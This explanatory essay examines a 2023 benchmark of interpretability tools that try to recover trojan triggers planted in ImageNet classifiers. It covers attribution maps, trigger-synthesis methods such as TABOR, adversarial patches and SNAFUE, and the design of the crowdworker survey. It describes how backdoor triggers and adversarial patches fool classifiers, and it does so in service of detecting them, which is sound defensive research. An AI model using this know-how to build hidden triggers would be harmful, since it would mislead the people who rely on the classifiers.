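
Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) used the same task in a larger study, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They asked 320 members of the public whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others also saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. Some of the photographs they judged had been altered to fool the classifier.

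| What participants saw besides the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar photographs helped significantly more than Grad-CAM, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another. The heatmap made without the classifier serves much the same purpose here as the edge detector did in the 2023 test. On dog breeds, the similar photographs and the Extremal Perturbation heatmaps both made people significantly less accurate. Eleven researchers who took a version of the ImageNet test also did better with photographs than with Grad-CAM (76.7% against 68.0%), but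 this is weak evidence because each group had only five or six people.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether heatmaps that overlapped better with the object in the picture led to more accurate answers. The highest correlation they found was 0.22, and most were close to zero. Their measure used boxes that people had drawn around ordinary objects, so the result doesn't transfer directly to planted stickers, but it is a reason to be careful with all the pixel scores above. Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less" compared with attribution tools. But they scored attribution by pixels and synthesis by people's answers, so the two sets of results aren't on the same scale.

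### Why not just look at the pictures?

If a hundred photographs all contain the same smiley, people may spot it just as easily without a heatmap. None of these studies tested this directly by showing people photographs that contain a trigger, with and without heatmaps, and asking them to name the trigger.

Attribution maps could add more when the pictures have several things in common. With the fork trojan, for example, a map could show whether the fork or the plate beside it mattered. But Casper and colleagues used only patch trojans in their attribution test. They knew exactly which pixels a pasted patch covered, but they would have needed someone to trace the fork's outline in each photograph. The 2023 result therefore leaves out the cases where attribution is most likely to be useful.

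Attribution can also help researchers search for failures. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have found failures in language models by starting from one text and using an attribution map to choose which words to change. This method finds problems close to an example the researcher already has.

Other users want to understand a single decision rather than find new bugs. Nguyen and colleagues open with questions of this kind, such as why a system suspected that a woman had breast cancer or that a man was a shoplifter. The person affected wants to know what in the picture led to the answer. Looking at a scan doesn't reveal which part of it the classifier used, so the objection that one could simply look at the picture has little force here. But these users need an accurate map at least as much as an engineer does. If a tool marks the teapot when the smiley caused the answer,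 it could also give a patient or a suspect the wrong reason for a decision, and they would have no planted trigger to check it against.

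## Testing tools that generate pictures of an unknown trigger

An engineer who has never seen the smiley sticker has no suitable photograph to run an attribution tool on. But she can run the classifier on any picture, so she can search for pictures that it labels "bullfrog". All nine synthesis tools in the 2023 benchmark automate some version of this search. They differ mainly in the kinds of picture they can produce, which affects what they can find and whether a person will recognise it.

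### The search behind the tools

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, write the search as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified form, the tool looks for the δ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

E[ −log p(y | A(x, δ, t, l)) ] + λR(δ)

- y is the target class, such as "bullfrog".
- δ is whatever the tool adjusts. In the simplest case, it is the colours of the pixels in a small square patch.
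- x is a source photograph, for example of a teapot.
- t is a random transformation of the patch, such as a rotation or a blur.
- l is the place in the photograph where the patch goes.
- A(x, δ, t, l) is the finished picture, with the transformed patch pasted into the photograph.
- p(y | …) is the probability that the classifier gives the target class for that picture.
- E is the average over many random choices of x, t and l.
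- R(δ) is a penalty on pictures of a kind the tool's designers don't want, and λ sets how much it counts.

The term −log p, called the cross-entropy loss, is 6.9 when the classifier gives "bullfrog" a probability of 0.001, and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9. The tool starts with a random δ, pastes the patch into a batch of photographs, and computes which small change to δ would lower the average loss fastest. It makes that change and repeats with new photographs. One of the tools, SNAFUE, uses 64 batches of 32 pasted copies for each patch, or 2,048 pictures.

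The averaging matters because a classifier is easy to fool on a single picture, even with changes too slight for a person to notice. A patch that has to work on teapots, sofas and snakes, in different places and at different angles, can't depend on the details of one photograph.

Designers can restrict a tool's pictures in two ways, which together make up the tool's prior. They can use a penalty R, commonly total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle. They can also restrict δ itself. If the tool can only adjust the settings of an image generator, it can only produce pictures that the generator can produce, even with λ set to zero.

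Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *TABOR* that an optimiser searching for a trigger can always find some solution for any target class, even if the classifier has no trojan. For "bullfrog", the solution may just be a picture of a frog, because frogs also raise the bullfrog score.

### What the user has to know beforehand

Casper and colleagues gave each tool the target class, but an engineer looking for unknown bugs wouldn't know to pick "bullfrog". With 100 runs per class, covering all 1,000 classes would take 100,000 runs of each tool, and somebody would have to look at the results.

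The researchers also supplied the source class for the four trojans that have one. For example, when a tool searched for the green star, it pasted its patches into photographs of wallets. Without that information, an engineer would face 999,000 possible pairs of source and target. The four feature visualisation tools couldn't use the source class because they don't paste anything into photographs.

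TABOR searches for a trigger in one part of the picture, but a style trojan changes the whole picture, so the researchers let TABOR alter every pixel when looking for a style. They also tuned its settings for their ImageNet trojans, after reproducing its original results on small triggers. Both steps used additional information that an engineer with an unknown bug wouldn't have.

The researchers kept the ten pictures out of 100 with the best loss. An engineer who didn't know the trigger could use the same rule, and it prevented anyone from picking the pictures that looked most like a fork. However, the loss measures how strongly a picture affects the classifier, not how easily a person can tell what it shows, so the survey may have left out a picture in which the fork was clear.

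The ten best pictures may also be ten versions of the same thing. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) tried making between 4 and 64 synthetic patches for each pair of classes. Extra patches hardly improved the later stages of their method, probably because the patches were redundant, and they warn that such a set may miss other weaknesses. In the benchmark, both the planted trigger and the ordinary appearance of the target class raise that class's score. For the cicada class, whose trigger is a fork, all ten pictures could show wings if wings happen to give a lower loss than forks. Choosing ten pictures that differ from one another would reduce this risk, but some of them would be weaker.

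### Masks and patterns

Two of the methods come from computer security, where the user wants to know whether a model contains a trojan at all. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, gives the example of a face recogniser that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a specific symbol is present. Its method isn't one of the nine in the benchmark, but TABOR builds on it.

Neural Cleanse searches for a mask M and a pattern Δ, and combines them with a photograph x like this:

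x ⊙ (1 − M) + Δ ⊙ M

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The picture shows the pattern where the mask is 1 and the original photograph where the mask is 0. The mask therefore gives the trigger's shape and position, and the pattern gives its colours. A mask can take any shape, whereas a patch tool uses a square whose size must be set in advance.

The method repeats the search for each label and measures the size of the resulting trigger. Without a trojan, it may take a large change to make the classifier label arbitrary photographs "bullfrog". If a small sticker is enough for "bullfrog" but every other label needs a much larger change, "bullfrog" is suspicious. The usual form of the method also adds the size of the mask to the loss, which steers the search toward small triggers. Other researchers' descriptions can be confusing on this point, because Guo and colleagues write the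 search without that penalty and Casper and colleagues call Neural Cleanse unregularized.

Guo and colleagues ran the search without added penalties on one clean and one trojaned classifier of traffic signs, and looked at what went wrong. They then designed TABOR with a penalty for each of four problems:

- Some false triggers were far too large, so TABOR penalises the size of the mask and any colour left outside it.
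- Some consisted of scattered pixels, so it penalises differences between neighbouring values.
- Some covered the traffic sign itself. TABOR blanks out the masked region and penalises the trigger if the classifier can no longer recognise the original sign.
- Some contained the real trigger along with irrelevant surroundings. TABOR shows the classifier the trigger alone, on an empty background, and penalises it if the classifier doesn't give the target class.

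The program adjusts the six weights on these penalties as it runs. It raises them while the trigger fools the classifier often enough and lowers them otherwise.

The third penalty follows from Guo and colleagues' assumption that attackers use only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corner of a picture, since a sticker in the middle might cover what a person looks at. This is reasonable for a traffic sign, but the forks and sandwiches in ImageNet photographs are often in the middle, and the stickers in the 2023 benchmark could be anywhere.

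The fourth penalty causes a problem specific to trojans with a source class. An empty background contains no wallet, so a correct reconstruction of the green star should fail TABOR's test. Casper and colleagues mention only added penalties on the "size and norm" of the trigger, so their version may have left this one out. If they kept it, it penalized correct reconstructions of the green star and the strawberry.

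### Pictures made from nothing

Feature visualisation optimises a whole picture without using source photographs. The loss is the negative of a neuron's activity, so the search finds a picture that activates that neuron as much as possible. Casper and colleagues applied it to two kinds of neuron and represented the picture in two ways, which makes four of the nine tools.

The Fourier version describes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the whole picture to fine ones a few pixels wide, and adjusts the strength of each. Any picture can be written this way, but using waves changes which picture the search reaches first. Adjusting one wave changes the whole picture instead of a single pixel, and implementations usually give the broad waves more weight, so fine noise builds up more slowly.

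In the CPPN version, a small neural network draws the picture by converting each point's coordinates into a colour, and the search adjusts the network's weights. The network tends to give neighbouring points similar colours, so the pictures have smooth areas and clean curves. This suits a yellow smiley face much better than wood grain, which has thousands of fine irregular lines that a small network can't easily draw.

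In both versions, the obvious neuron to visualise is the output for the target class. The resulting picture shows whatever the classifier associates with "bullfrog", so frog skin and ponds can leave less room for smileys. The lack of source photographs makes the single-class trojans even harder to find. A picture sets off the green star trojan only if it contains both a star and something like a wallet, so the search has to create both at once. A patch tool that pastes its patches onto photographs of wallets needs to find only the star.

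Casper and colleagues (2021) found an example of this difference in an ordinary classifier. Patches optimised on photographs of Indian elephants contained blue objects, and pasting a blue object into such photographs could change the label to "African elephant". When the researchers visualised the two elephant outputs, the African elephant pictures had no more blue in them than the Indian ones. Blue affects the label only in combination with an Indian elephant, so pictures of a typical African elephant don't reveal its effect.

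The other two feature visualisation tools work on neurons in the layer just before the output. Casper and colleagues chose these neurons by passing held-out photographs through the classifier and doubling the activity of one neuron at a time. They then visualised the ten neurons whose doubling raised the target class's score most on average. Some runs failed and produced only a grey picture.

This way of choosing neurons probably makes a sticker harder to find. The score for "bullfrog" is a weighted sum of the activities in that layer, so doubling a neuron's activity a adds w × a to the score, where w is the neuron's weight for "bullfrog". Suppose one neuron responds only to smileys and has a weight of 2, while another responds to wet green skin and has a weight of 0.3. On ordinary photographs, which contain no smiley stickers, the smiley neuron might have an average activity of 0.01 and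 the skin neuron 0.5. Doubling the smiley neuron's activity then adds 0.02 to the score, while doubling the skin neuron's adds 0.15, so the skin neuron ranks higher despite its much smaller weight. Ranking neurons by weight alone would avoid this.

Casper and colleagues offer two other reasons why inner neurons may be a poor guide to the trigger. A network usually recognises a feature through a pattern of activity across many neurons, so there may be no single neuron that represents the smiley. Using ten neurons also brings in ten sets of features, most of which have little to do with the trigger.

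### Patches made of pixels and patches made by a generator

Optimizing an adversarial patch is the most direct version of the search. The tool adjusts the pixels of a square, pastes it into random photographs at random places, and penalizes total variation. It can produce almost any small picture, including an exact copy of the smiley.

Many patterns that work on a classifier mean nothing to a person. In a 2021 paper by Casper and colleagues, a pixel patch that made the classifier label bees as flies had fine, busy patterns and no clear objects. A patch made with an image generator for the same purpose contained coloured circles. The circles reminded the researchers of traffic lights, so they pasted a photograph of one next to a bee. The classifier had labelled the original picture "bee" with 55% confidence, but it labelled the picture with the traffic light "fly" with 97% confidence.

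The generator in these experiments was BigGAN, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures through a series of layers. The tool makes each patch, which Casper and colleagues call a robust feature-level adversary, by changing the activity in one of the generator's middle layers while it produces a picture. Here δ is that change. The later layers still draw edges, surfaces and shapes as they learned to from photographs, so the result tends to look like an object, even if nobody could say exactly which one.

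When the researchers compared seven variants of their method, with 250 patches for each, the plain pixel patches had the least effect on the classifier. A pixel patch can reproduce anything the generator draws, so the best possible pixel patch must be at least as good as the best generated one. The search must therefore be getting stuck at poor solutions in the larger space of pixels. This means a prior can help a tool find stronger patches as well as more recognisable ones.

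As a baseline in the same comparison, the researchers shrank real photographs of the target class to the size of a patch, one sixteenth of the picture, and pasted those in instead. The classifier's average confidence in the target class was only 0.0024, so a patch that works has an effect that a small picture of the target class does not.

Casper and colleagues also wanted patches that don't resemble the target class, since a picture of a frog that raises the score for "bullfrog" doesn't help someone look for bugs. To produce these "disguised" patches, they add three penalties. The first penalises patches that look fake to a discriminator, a network trained to tell real pictures from generated ones. The second is high when another classifier spreads its confidence over many labels, which pushes the patch to look like something definite. The third is high when that other classifier recognises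 the target class in the patch.

The 2021 method allows the classifier under examination to supply the third penalty. If that classifier were trojaned, it would label a perfect smiley "bullfrog" and penalise it heavily, so the search would move away from the trigger. A clean classifier penalises frogs but not smileys. The 2021 experiments used separately trained classifiers.

The second penalty could also cause trouble because it rewards a patch for looking like something that matches one of the other classifier's labels. An ImageNet classifier has labels for spatulas and ladles but none for forks, so a patch that begins to look like a fork might end up looking like a spatula instead. The description of the 2023 benchmark doesn't specify which of these penalties the tool used.

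In 2023, Casper and colleagues introduced a second way to use a generator. Instead of changing the activity in one layer for each patch, they fine-tuned the generator itself until it produced adversarial patches. In the formula, δ now stands for the generator's weights. The first method needs a new search for every patch, while the fine-tuned generator can produce hundreds in moments, which makes screening easy. The two methods produced different pictures for the same trojan. Fine-tuning gives the search more freedom because it can change how the generator draws, not just what it draws. But all the samples come from one training run, so they may miss the same things.

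### SNAFUE, which looks for photographs

Even when a generated picture clearly looks like a fork to a person, the classifier may be responding to a texture on the handle that no real fork has. SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings) tries to avoid this problem by giving the user real photographs. Casper and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and the 2023 benchmark included it as its ninth tool.

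1. Make synthetic patches. The tool uses the generator to make patches that raise the score for "cicada". In the 2022 experiments, it made 30 and kept the best ten.
2. Compute embeddings. It runs each patch through the trojaned classifier and records the activity in the layer before the output. This list of numbers, the embedding, summarises what the classifier detects in the patch. The tool does the same for a collection of 265,457 natural pictures, which it has to process only once for each classifier.
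3. Adjust the numbers. If a number varies a lot among the ten synthetic patches, it probably isn't essential, so the tool reduces its influence. The weight is 1 minus the standard deviation divided by the mean, or zero if that would be negative. A number with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75.
4. Compare. The tool calculates the cosine similarity between each natural picture and each synthetic patch. This is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.
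5. Make a shortlist. It discards every natural picture for which the classifier ranks "cicada" among its ten likeliest labels, then takes the 300 that are most similar to any of the synthetic patches.
6. Test the shortlist. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 source photographs at random places and keeps the ten that raise the classifier's confidence in "cicada" the most.

For each trojan, testing the 300 shortlisted pictures on 50 photographs takes 15,000 runs of the classifier, whereas testing the whole collection would take over 13 million. Most of SNAFUE's running time is spent on the synthetic patches.

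The collection combines ImageNet's held-out photographs with three other sets, including one of surfaces and materials. The sizes given for the four sets add up to 245,453 images, about 20,000 fewer than the stated total, so one of the published numbers must be wrong. The error makes no practical difference to the method.

SNAFUE multiplies the embedding of each synthetic patch by a number between 0 and 1, according to how well the patch fooled the classifier, to give successful patches more influence. But cosine similarity depends only on an embedding's direction, which doesn't change when the embedding is multiplied by a positive number. In the published formulas, the weighting therefore has no effect except to remove the worst patch, whose weight is zero. The code may apply the weights differently.

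### How SNAFUE fails

Casper and colleagues list five ways SNAFUE can fail. The simplest is that the collection may not contain the feature. If the collection had no cartoon faces, SNAFUE could at best return something similar to the smiley, such as a lemon or a yellow button.

SNAFUE can also miss a feature that is in the collection. When the researchers added the four actual stickers to the natural pictures and ran the search again, the correct sticker appeared among the final ten in only two of the four cases. The stickers make the classifier give the target class on at least 92% of suitable photographs, and very few other pictures in the collection can have been as effective. The two missing stickers would therefore almost certainly have passed the last step if they had reached it, so SNAFUE must have dropped them earlier.

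The filter in the fifth step is one possible cause. It is meant to remove frogs when the target is "bullfrog", but it relies on the trojaned classifier. If the classifier ranks "bullfrog" among its ten most likely labels for the smiley sticker alone, the filter removes the sticker. The green star and the strawberry would be less likely to be removed, since they are meant to work only on wallets and red wolves. Casper and colleagues don't say which two stickers SNAFUE recovered, so this is only a guess, but anyone with the trojaned classifier could check by running the four stickers through it. The same filter would discard many photographs of forks, the ones that the trojan affects most. A filter that used a clean classifier would still remove frogs and cicadas, but not triggers.

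The third kind of failure is that pictures resembling the target class are not filtered out. When the researchers looked for features that make a classifier mistake a hippopotamus for an Indian elephant, SNAFUE returned pictures of African elephants. People learn nothing from these pictures, even though they raise the score.

The last two problems arise when a person looks at the pictures. One is that the ten photographs may have nothing obvious in common, as in a search for features that make the classifier mistake damselflies for dragonflies. The other is that they may have too much in common. For two dog breeds, the redbone and the vizsla, several of the photographs shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and the researchers couldn't tell by looking which mattered. This is a drawback of using real photographs, which are full of incidental detail. Most of what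 appears in a synthetic patch is there because it served the search's goal, even if a person can't say what it is.

### What a stronger prior costs

The table summarises the nine tools. Each form of feature visualisation counts as two tools because the researchers applied it to both target outputs and inner neurons.

| Tool | What the search adjusts or selects | Source photographs | What the prior favours |
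|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | A mask and a pattern | Yes | Small, compact triggers |
| Fourier feature visualisation (two tools) | Waves that make up a whole picture | No | Broad patterns, but only weakly |
| CPPN feature visualisation (two tools) | A small network that draws a whole picture | No | Smooth areas and clean curves |
| Adversarial patch | Pixels | Yes | Patches without speckle |
| Feature-level adversary, perturbed generator | Activity inside an image generator | Yes | Things that look like parts of photographs |
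| Feature-level adversary, fine-tuned generator | The generator's internal numbers | Yes | Similar, with more freedom |
| SNAFUE | A choice among natural pictures | Yes | Real objects and materials |

A tool with a weak prior can produce the trigger, but it can also produce many patterns that no one could name. A strong prior rules out most of those patterns, but it may also rule out the trigger. BigGAN learned from photographs, so it may be unable to draw a flat cartoon star, and SNAFUE can only return images that are already in its collection.

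A strong prior can also make a tool suggest something the classifier never learned. SNAFUE always returns photographs, so a person can nearly always name something in them even when the search has failed, whereas noise from an adversarial patch at least looks like a failure. The generator tools can mislead people more subtly. Casper and colleagues describe a patch for the target class "pufferfish" that clearly showed a crane, the bird. The classifier labelled the patch "crane" when it filled the picture. On close inspection, the crane had colours and markings like a pufferfish's, and the researchers suspect that these became more prominent when the patch was small. A user who concluded that cranes make the classifier output "pufferfish" would probably be wrong, and could check by pasting in ordinary photographs of cranes.

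Because each prior misses different things, Casper and colleagues recommend using several tools together rather than searching for a "silver bullet". This is sensible for an engineer, but it adds work. Nine tools with ten pictures each give her 90 pictures to look at, and if one tool suggests forks and another lace, she has to test both on the classifier. Priors also help most when the engineer can guess what kind of trigger to expect, which she can't do with a new bug.

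The choice of triggers also affects how the tools compare. A tool that draws recognisable things has an advantage when all the triggers are everyday objects and textures. If the triggers were stripes or abstract blotches, the tools might rank quite differently. The benchmark also doesn't directly measure false suggestions, because every target class in it has a trojan. Running the tools on the original ResNet50 with the same twelve target classes would measure them. If the pictures for "cicada" contained fork-like shapes there too, the shapes would have come from the tool's prior or the classifier's ordinary associations, not from the trojan.

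## Designing the questions for crowdworkers

A synthesis tool's pictures reveal a trojan only if someone can work out what they show. In the 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues asked crowdworkers to do this and scored each tool by the share who picked the right trigger from a list. The score therefore depends on the list, the instructions and the participants as well as the tool.

### The 2023 survey

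The researchers ran ten surveys. Nine each used pictures from a single tool, and the tenth used pictures from all nine tools. Each survey went to 100 people, and nobody could take more than one, so 1,000 people took part. Casper told Filan that the participants were English-speaking adults on a crowdwork platform, where many people do such tasks as a main or side job.

Each question dealt with one trojan. Participants saw ten pictures, read that algorithms had made them, and answered a question such as "Which of the 8 images below do they remind you of?" For the patch and style trojans, the eight options were images, including one of the real trigger. The options for the natural features were words, such as "fork". Another question was an attention check, with pictures that clearly showed one thing. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got it wrong.

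The paper's main text gives 13 questions per survey and its appendix gives 12. The correct number must be 13, for twelve trojans and one check. The paper doesn't report how many people failed the check. It gives results as shares of 100 people, but each survey went to only 100, so the researchers either replaced those who failed or calculated some percentages from slightly smaller groups. This hardly matters if few people failed. With 90 people instead of 100, the margin of error would be about 5% wider.

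One attention check with eight options is fairly good at removing people who click at random, because only one in eight of them will pass. Suppose 20 people in a group of 100 click at random. On average, two or three of them will pass, and a tool that lets 90% of attentive people answer correctly will score about 88%. The check works much less well against people who look carefully at one question and rush through the rest. It also removes anyone who tried but couldn't make sense of the pictures, which could raise the scores slightly.

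### Multiple choice or free description

Casper and colleagues chose multiple choice to make the analysis objective. If participants described the pictures in their own words, somebody would have to judge whether "a rake", "a comb" or "metal spikes" was close enough to a fork, and a judge who knew the answer might be generous. Multiple choice also gives a chance rate of 12.5%, while free description has no obvious one.

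The disadvantage is that the list gives away most of the answer. A survey participant only has to decide which of eight things fits best, whereas an engineer looking for an unknown bug could be dealing with any of thousands of objects and textures. The participant may recognise a fork on the list without having thought of one while looking at the pictures. A high score therefore shows that the pictures contain enough information to separate a fork from seven alternatives, which is less than an engineer needs.

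Researchers could collect both kinds of answer by asking for a short description before showing the options. Two people who don't know the trigger could then match each description to one of the options, to keep the judging fairly objective. This approach would take longer and cost more, but it would show how much seeing the options helps people identify the trigger.

Using images as the options for some trojans and words for others also means that differences in score between stickers and forks could partly come from the format. Someone who sees a yellow blob in the tool's pictures can match it to an image of a yellow smiley without recognising a face. With words, she has to identify the object, or at least imagine what a fork looks like and compare. But the word "fork" covers every fork, while an image shows only one version of the trigger, which may differ from the one in the tool's pictures.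 It isn't obvious which format is easier. Giving half of the participants words and the other half images for the same trojan would measure the difference.

### Choosing the wrong answers

Each question has seven wrong options, called distractors. Casper and colleagues aimed for moderate difficulty, so they chose objects with similar colours or a similar meaning to the trigger. When the trigger was a fork, the distractors were other things found in a kitchen, including a bowl. Anyone who saw something metallic would choose the fork over a horse, a cloud or a bus, but hardly anyone could pick it out from seven other forks with different handles.

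Distractors with similar colours and distractors with similar meanings test different abilities. People can't pick out a strawberry just by noticing a lot of red if a distractor has the same colours, or a fork just by recognising cutlery if a spoon is also an option. The survey therefore gives a tool no credit for revealing only that the trigger is cutlery, although that would be very useful for debugging. An engineer who suspected that cutlery made the classifier output "cicada" could test forks, knives and spoons in a few minutes.

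The researchers chose the distractors for each trojan separately, and the paper doesn't show that the twelve lists are equally hard. This matters little when comparing two tools on the same trojan, because both groups chose from the same list. Comparing one trojan with another is less reliable. If more people identify the donut than the apple, the tools may have drawn donuts better, or the apple's distractors may have been more similar to it.

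For natural features, a distractor can be partly right. If the classifier learned to respond to laid tables as well as to forks, bowls may also raise its score for "cicada". Choosing distractors similar in meaning to the trigger makes this more likely, because related things often appear in the same photographs. The researchers could have ruled this out by putting each distractor into new photographs and keeping only the distractors that barely changed the score for the target class.

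### When nothing on the list fits

Participants had to choose one of the eight options even if the pictures looked like none of them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a failed tool look successful, because a picture can look more like a fork than a bowl without looking much like either. They suspect this happened with some of the style trojans and with TABOR, whose pictures looked essentially like noise.

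The answer options can change a tool's score even when the tool shows people the same amount. Suppose 20 out of 100 people recognise a fork in the tool's pictures and the other 80 recognise nothing. If those 80 spread their guesses evenly over eight options, ten of them choose the fork and the tool scores 30%. But if the pictures are greyish and the fork is the only grey option, all 80 may choose it, which would raise the score to 100%. If the only grey option is a spoon instead, all 80 may choose that, and the score would fall to 20%.

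Adding a ninth option, "none of these", would separate the 80 from the 20, but only if people used it the same way. Some would choose it whenever they had any doubt, while others would avoid it because it feels like giving up. A tool's score would then depend partly on how cautious its group was. Forced choice avoids this problem, which is why researchers who study perception often prefer it.

Researchers could keep the forced choice and also ask people how confident they are. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) had participants choose between two photographs by clicking a number from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident) below one of them. In the trojan survey, these ratings would distinguish a tool that led 60 people to choose "fork" confidently from one that led 60 people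 to choose it with little confidence. Researchers could also include a few questions that leave the true trigger out of the answer choices. If many people still chose an answer confidently, their confidence on the other questions would be less informative.

### The fork that looked like a bowl

The fork trojan is the clearest example of how much the interpretation of a picture can depend on the viewer. The pictures from the fine-tuned generator looked to Casper a little like a pile of spaghetti in the middle, against a grey background with stripes like the tines of a fork. Casper says the participants answered "bowl", and Casper and colleagues report that only 1% chose the fork. If 100 people guessed at random, a result that low would occur about once in 40,000 surveys, so the pictures must have led them away from the right answer.

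Casper told Filan that he could understand the choice, since the spaghetti is in the foreground and looks like food in a bowl. He thought he would probably have answered "fork" himself, because he works with such pictures a lot and knows that stripes often strongly affect the feature detectors inside networks. Somebody with that experience might look past the object in the middle and consider which part of the picture the classifier was responding to.

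Casper already knew that the trigger was a fork when he said this, and he admitted that he might be speculating too much. Stripes also occur on tablecloths, radiators and zebras, and tines are much easier to see once one knows to look for them. A fair test would show the same ten pictures to specialists who haven't read the paper.

The answer "bowl" is also worth testing on the classifier, because participants may have found a real association that the answer key leaves out. The paper doesn't report this test, which would need only a few dozen pictures of bowls.

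People had no such trouble with the pictures from the closely related tool that changes the activity inside the generator, and 98% of those who saw them chose the fork. Among people who saw the pictures from all nine tools, 88% did. Chance would not easily explain this ten-point difference, so the additional pictures probably misled some people.

### Whether training would help

The survey didn't explain to participants how the tools work. This kept it short and meant that every group started with the same knowledge, but an engineer would normally know something about the tool she is using. Casper called this an important gap and expected people who know a tool well to do better with it. He had informally shown some of the pictures for the patch trojans to colleagues and to Filan, and recalled that they usually got about two out of four, though this is far too little data to estimate anything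 from. Casper described the survey results as "a probable floor, at least on average".

This is plausible as a claim about the participants' skill, but much weaker as a claim about how well an engineer would do with an unknown bug. An engineer would know more about the tools and could test her guesses. But she wouldn't get a list of eight options, and nobody would have told her to look at "cicada" in the first place. No one has measured how much each of these differences matters, so the figure for engineers could be higher or lower than the survey's.

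There is also some evidence that expertise helps less than expected. Borowski and colleagues compared ten people who were familiar with image networks, most of them also with feature visualisation, with 13 who were not. Both groups saw pictures that strongly activate part of a network and had to predict which of two photographs would also activate it. The researchers expected the experts to do better but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage. The lay participants also had a personal explanation of the task, practice questions and feedback after every answer, so they were better prepared than the crowdworkers in the trojan survey.

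This suggests that a few minutes of practice might replace much of the expertise. Researchers could plant several extra trojans for training only, show people the pictures a tool produces for each one, and reveal the trigger after each answer. Someone who had twice seen the stripes in the background turn out to be the trigger might look at the spaghetti differently. Researchers would have to vary the practice triggers, or people would learn what sort of answer to expect instead of how to read the tool's pictures.

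Where participants live may also affect their answers. Casper mentioned that people in places where forks are less common may be slower to see one in a vague shape. He wasn't very worried, because the triggers were such ordinary things.

### Separate groups for each tool

Casper and colleagues gave each tool its own group of people, because someone who saw a good tool's pictures of the smiley and then a bad tool's would already know the answer the second time. The groups may differ in skill or effort, but with 100 people in each, chance differences are modest, with a standard error of at most five percentage points on any one question.

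Each survey could have mixed the tools. One person might see TABOR's pictures for the smiley, SNAFUE's for the fork and an adversarial patch for the elephant skin, and the next person a different combination. Nobody would see the same trojan twice, so nobody could learn an answer from one tool's pictures and reuse it for another's. With 1,000 participants, each combination of tool and trojan would still get 100 answers, and people from the whole sample would judge every tool. But participants would never get used to one kind of picture, which would matter if they were going to be trained.

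Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested each method on a separate group of participants so that researchers could add methods later without repeating the old ones. This only works if the new participants are similar to the earlier ones. A group recruited in 2026 may differ from the groups of 2023 in many ways, so anyone testing a new tool should also rerun at least one old tool.

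Participants in the tenth survey saw pictures from all nine tools, presumably 90 for each question, while participants in the other surveys saw ten. If the tenth group did better, the reason could be the variety of tools or the number of pictures. To find out which, the researchers could have shown another group 90 of the 100 pictures that the best single tool had made.

### Three missing control groups

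The benchmark compares people's answers with uniform random guessing. A control group would show how people answer when the tool gives them no information about the trojan. There are three kinds of control, and each would test something different.

Showing people noise instead of the tool's pictures would reveal which options are popular for reasons unrelated to the tool. If 30% of people chose a smiley when shown coloured speckle, because faces attract attention, then a tool that scored 30% on the smiley would have achieved nothing, even though guessing at random would score only 12.5%. The noise should have the same colours as the tool's pictures, since people may choose by colour. Cutting those pictures into small squares and shuffling them would keep the colours the same. Pairing the pictures for one trojan with the options for another is even easier, because it requires no new pictures.

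Another group could look at pictures that the same tool made from a clean classifier for the same target class. This matters most for the apple trojan, because even a clean classifier may associate apples with its target class, "bucket". Showing people noise wouldn't reveal that association, because noise contains no apples. If 40% of people chose the apple with the clean classifier and 90% with the trojaned one, the trojan would account for only the 50-point difference.

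The last group would see ordinary photographs. The researchers could take the held-out photographs that the trojaned classifier scores highest for "cicada", remove the photographs of actual cicadas, and show people the top ten that remain. Some of these photographs would probably show other insects, which even a clean classifier confuses with cicadas, but several might show forks. If people named the fork as often from these photographs as from a synthesis tool's images, the tool would have added little for this trojan.

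These groups would cost about as much as the original survey. With 100 people per group, the noise and the photographs need one group each and the clean classifier needs nine, one for each tool, for a total of 1,100 additional participants. Running the clean comparison only for the four best tools would reduce this to 600.

### Two studies that measured the baseline

Two studies of feature visualisation had already included such comparisons, though neither used trojans. The researchers picked units inside an ordinary network, InceptionV1, and tested whether pictures helped people predict what would activate those units. The pictures came from the same general approach as the benchmark's Fourier tools.

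In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, ten people sat in a darkened room with their heads on a chinrest. Each screen showed nine reference pictures that strongly activated a unit, nine that did the opposite, and two photographs between the two sets. Participants had to choose which of the two photographs would also strongly activate the unit. The reference pictures were sometimes synthetic and sometimes real photographs, and sometimes there were none.

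Zimmermann and colleagues made the question harder and moved it online. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square. They placed one square where it reduced the unit's activity the most and the other where it reduced the activity the least. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Five separate groups of 50 crowdworkers saw different reference pictures, or none. In both studies, random guessing would get half the answers right.

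| Reference pictures | Borowski and colleagues | Zimmermann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Real photographs | 92% | 66% to 67% |

The top row matters most for the trojan survey. Without any reference pictures, Zimmermann's participants still got 60% right. They may have assumed, for example, that covering the main object matters more than covering a patch of sky. With synthetic pictures, participants scored 17 percentage points above random guessing, but only seven points above the score without references. In the easier task, people without references scored close to 50%, so the researchers couldn't have known the right baseline without measuring it.

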